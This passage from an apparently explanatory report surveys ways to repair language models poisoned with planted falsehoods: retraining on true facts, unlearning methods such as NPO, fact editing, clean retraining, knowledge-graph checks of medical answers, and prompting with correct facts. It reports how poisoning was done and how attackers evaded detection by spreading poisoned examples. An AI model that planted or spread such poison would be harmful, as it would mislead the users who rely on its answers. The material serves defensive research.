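The wrong picks also don't seem to come from a surviving belief in the false capitals, which the corrected models chose on only 25 of 825 boards. The corrected models answered "true" about half the time, whether or not "true" was the right answer. On questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where believing the false capital wouldn't change the answer, they were right 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

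Since the clean models kept the skill through identical training, the poisoning must have made the other models fragile, though it is unclear how. The false capitals in this study were the true capitals of other affected countries, so the correction had to undo a set of linked errors at once, which may have been unusually disruptive.

The result is also narrow, because the 10.8% figure comes from only one small model with three training runs. The researchers started with nine combinations of model and type of fact, but dropped six because truthfully trained models couldn't play the game well enough. In two of the remaining three, at least one clean model also fell below 80% accuracy after correction, so the losses there can't be attributed to poisoning.

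Correction can also damage a model that was never poisoned. A corrected Llama model gave no valid answers on the written decision test that truthfully trained Llama had also failed. When the researchers added practice on invented decision tasks to the correction of a Gemma model, it passed both the factual and the decision tests in 3 of 24 cases, compared with 7 when they used the facts alone. The clean controls again did badly.

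The milder poisoning still had an effect after correction. The true capital led the false one by about 5 log units in the poisoned models, compared with 13 to 17 in the clean ones. The false association was also easier to call up in the poisoned models. When told to use the false capital in the game, they did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

Corrections seem to last. After Llama and Gemma models had relearned the true capitals, they were trained on another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text, and neither gave a false capital on any of its 48 test questions. A developer could reasonably start with truthful training, provided they compare the repaired model with a clean model given the same extra training, on tasks as well as questions. More varied text might do less damage than the short, repetitive sentences used here, but that is a guess.

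### Unlearning the poisoned documents

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents. The developer needs those documents, but doesn't need to know the right answers. The basic method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the documents less probable. The developer usually trains on ordinary text at the same time to preserve the rest of what the model learned.

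Lowering the probability of a false answer doesn't necessarily restore the true one. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested this with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,000 passages of false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, then tried three unlearning methods. The table shows the results for one mixture of false claims and unrelated true ones. The last three columns cover only the facts that the model got wrong because of the poisoning.

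| Model | Facts correct | Truth recovered | New wrong answer | Planted answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 65.8% | – | – | – |
| After poisoning | 45.7% | – | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21% | 66% | 12% |
| KL divergence | 42.0% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| Negative preference optimization | 63.4% | 73% | 20% | 6% |

Gradient ascent removed most of the planted answers and left the model less accurate than before the repair. The KL method, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from what they were, had a similar problem. Negative preference optimization (NPO) did much better, probably because it knows when to stop. For each token it minimizes

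loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the poisoned model, and β is a setting. The resulting push, relative to gradient ascent, is

push = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the push starts at 1 and drops to about 0.18 once the token's probability falls to a tenth of its original value, while with gradient ascent it stays at 1.

The unlearning documents never stated the true answers, so NPO's success means that those answers were still in the weights. Unlearning therefore can't restore what a model never knew well. Rezaei and colleagues found that true answers about citizenship and languages usually came back, while those about causes of death and awards mostly didn't.

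Their set-up also made the repair easier than it would be in practice. The poisoning and the unlearning changed the same small set of added parameters, whereas false claims from pretraining could affect any of the weights. When they poisoned the model less neatly, by replacing common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

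The most favorable results for unlearning come from models that summarize articles. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned 5% to 20% of the fine-tuning examples in several ways, including changing a name or number in a summary and shifting how it portrayed a demographic group. They used influence functions to find the examples that most affected the model, then applied gradient ascent to the suspicious ones among them, stopping if summary quality dropped too far.

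At a poisoning rate of 10%, this removed the unwanted behavior in 85.3% of cases, with almost no loss on a standard measure of summary quality. The figure was about the same for factual changes (85.6%) and biased portrayals (84.8%). But a false web page, unlike a false summary, doesn't come with a source article to check it against. And when attackers spread their examples across high, medium and low influence, the share detected fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

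Other tests have gone worse. In work by Pawelczyk and colleagues, cited in *Position* (2026), unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even though they were given exactly the poisoned examples.

### Relapse

Unlearned material also tends to come back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) started with models that scored 0% on facts they had supposedly forgotten. Fine-tuning them on 1,000 ordinary instruction examples brought back some of the facts in most of the models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites three other studies in which models recovered forgotten answers after training on data that contained none of them.

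In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of the hazardous biology knowledge the researchers had removed. Their method held up best against fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, but not against fine-tuning on related biology papers. They point out that a company can reapply the unlearning update with little compute each time it fine-tunes the model. This wouldn't help with a model whose weights are public, since whoever fine-tunes it next may not know it needs repair.

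*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning methods either leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasizing key words in the prompt, or damage the model so much that it loses other knowledge. These studies mostly removed genuine knowledge. A planted falsehood might be less likely to return, because the true answer competes with it, but the experiments don't establish this.

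### Editing a single fact

Model editing changes one association directly, and unlike unlearning it requires the correct answer. *REPAIR* (2025) describes the best-known method, ROME, which finds the middle layers where a model seems to store a fact and makes a small change to one weight matrix. In simplified form:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)aᵀ, where aᵀk = 1

Here k is the layer's representation of the subject, such as France, and v is an output that leads the model to say "Paris". Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The editor chooses a so that its product with other subjects' representations is close to zero, which leaves their outputs nearly unchanged.

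An edited model may say "Paris" without reasoning from it, as the multi-hop tests showed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists such superficial edits as an unsolved problem, along with edits that involve several facts about the same subject. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) asked edited models to judge statements as true or false, and concluded that editing makes models produce the target words without enough regard for what the question means. Slocum and colleagues found that edits could not implant false claims deeply, and there is little reason to expect edits to implant true claims more deeply.

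*KLOD* (2026) reviews evidence that edits can also harm reasoning and question answering, and that the damage accumulates as a developer makes more of them. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an edit changes activations in a limited part of the network, and later fine-tuning can overwrite it by making broader changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning may edit models better than its reputation suggests. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier comparisons trained a model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved to the next, so each new fact interfered with the last. Training on all the facts in small batches, with several passes through the whole set, worked much better. This method is close to the truthful training described above and would need the same checks for damage.

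### Retraining without the poison

Retraining from clean data is the only remedy that removes the cause, provided the developer can find all the poisoned data. In Thota and Nilizadeh's comparison, retraining removed the unwanted behavior completely and took 18 minutes, against 14 for the unlearning step. With small models and small datasets, there is little reason to accept unlearning's 85%.

Rezaei and colleagues call retraining at the scale of pretraining computationally infeasible. Tian and Rizoiu's correction used about 2 million tokens, while a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens would be roughly 5 million times as long. Few developers would repeat a run of that length to correct a single false belief, such as a wrong baking temperature.

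A developer may not have to retrain the current model from scratch. If the false text entered during a late stage, such as midtraining or a company's own fine-tuning, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before that stage and repeat the training from there without the false text. If the claim entered in early pretraining, the developer can delete the documents now, patch the current model, and leave the full repair to the next one. Both approaches require tracing the claim to its sources. The developer still has reason to test the new model afterward, because some facts survived deletion in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment.

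### Checking medical answers

A check on a model's answers can work even if nobody has found or repaired the false belief. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), who ran the vaccine misinformation experiment, compared models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph. Such a graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". The check extracts the medical relationships from an answer and flags the answer if they don't match the graph.

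The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80% (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives 81.3%), so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. NYU Langone reports that the check ran in near-real time.

A much larger share of the flags would be false alarms in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If half the test passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of a real chatbot's answers were harmful, about 4% of the flags would be right. A hospital could still use the check to decide which answers need a second look, but it couldn't block every flagged answer.

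Medicine suits this approach because diseases and drugs have standard names, experts maintain databases of how they relate, and many dangerous errors are wrong links between two of them. A knowledge graph is much less useful for checking whether Citroën or Renault gives better roadside assistance. Even in medicine, it may flag a new treatment as an error until someone adds it to the graph.

The graph also has to be accurate. People build many of these graphs from published papers, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigated whether someone could corrupt them with papers written by a language model. If an attacker placed the same falsehood in both the training data and the graph, it would pass the check.

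### Putting the truth in the prompt

Explaining the legal categories in the prompt stopped the bushfire models from claiming arson arrests, but some counts were still wrong and one answer included additional, made-up legal categories. When the prompt included the correct numbers instead, the models preferred them in all 10 comparisons.

Similar help worked for capitals. In a small pilot with one corrected model, stating the true capital in the prompt raised correct decisions from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44. The poisoned Gemma model improved from 64 to 94 correct out of 96 on decisions that depended on the capital. This kind of help doesn't change the weights, so it works only while it is in the prompt.

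Someone also has to know what correct information to put in the prompt. Retrieval can supply it automatically, but the result is only as reliable as the sources. An open web search may return the attacker's own pages, which is also a risk for automated fact-checkers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* therefore recommends checking the provenance of retrieved documents and testing answers against biomedical databases. It also says that hidden instructions in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

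A fixed collection of trusted references avoids much of this but covers fewer topics. It also doesn't help if the model never looks anything up. An assistant asked to write oven software has no obvious reason to check the temperature for baking a cake, and it may put 450 °F in the code without the user ever seeing a claim about baking.

### Which remedy suits which claim

No study has compared all these remedies on the same poisoned model, so the matches below are partly inference.

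| Kind of claim | Remedies that suit it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts, such as capitals or drug interactions | Training on the truth; NPO if the documents are known; checks against a database | The answer may recover while related skills suffer |
| Recent events | Retrieval from chosen sources | Unlearning has little earlier knowledge to restore |
| Product preferences | Removing the documents and retraining; possibly unlearning | There is often no true answer to train on |
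| Misleading framings | References that spell out the relevant distinctions; training on corrected accounts | Checks on names and numbers miss the error |

For product preferences, it isn't obvious what a successful repair would look like. If an attacker made a model favor Citroën, training it to prefer Renault would only replace one bias with another. A better target is the preference of a similar model trained without the planted text, but few developers will have such a model. They could instead have the assistant look up current test results and explain what the comparison depends on, which would be more useful even if the model hadn't been poisoned.

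Framings are difficult to repair for a different reason. A clean model trained on the corrected bushfire posts learned to say "charged" instead of "arrested", but Tian and Rizoiu didn't try the posts on a model that had already learned the false story. The closest test of such a repair used Thota and Nilizadeh's biased summaries, but the researchers had written the slant themselves and knew what to look for.
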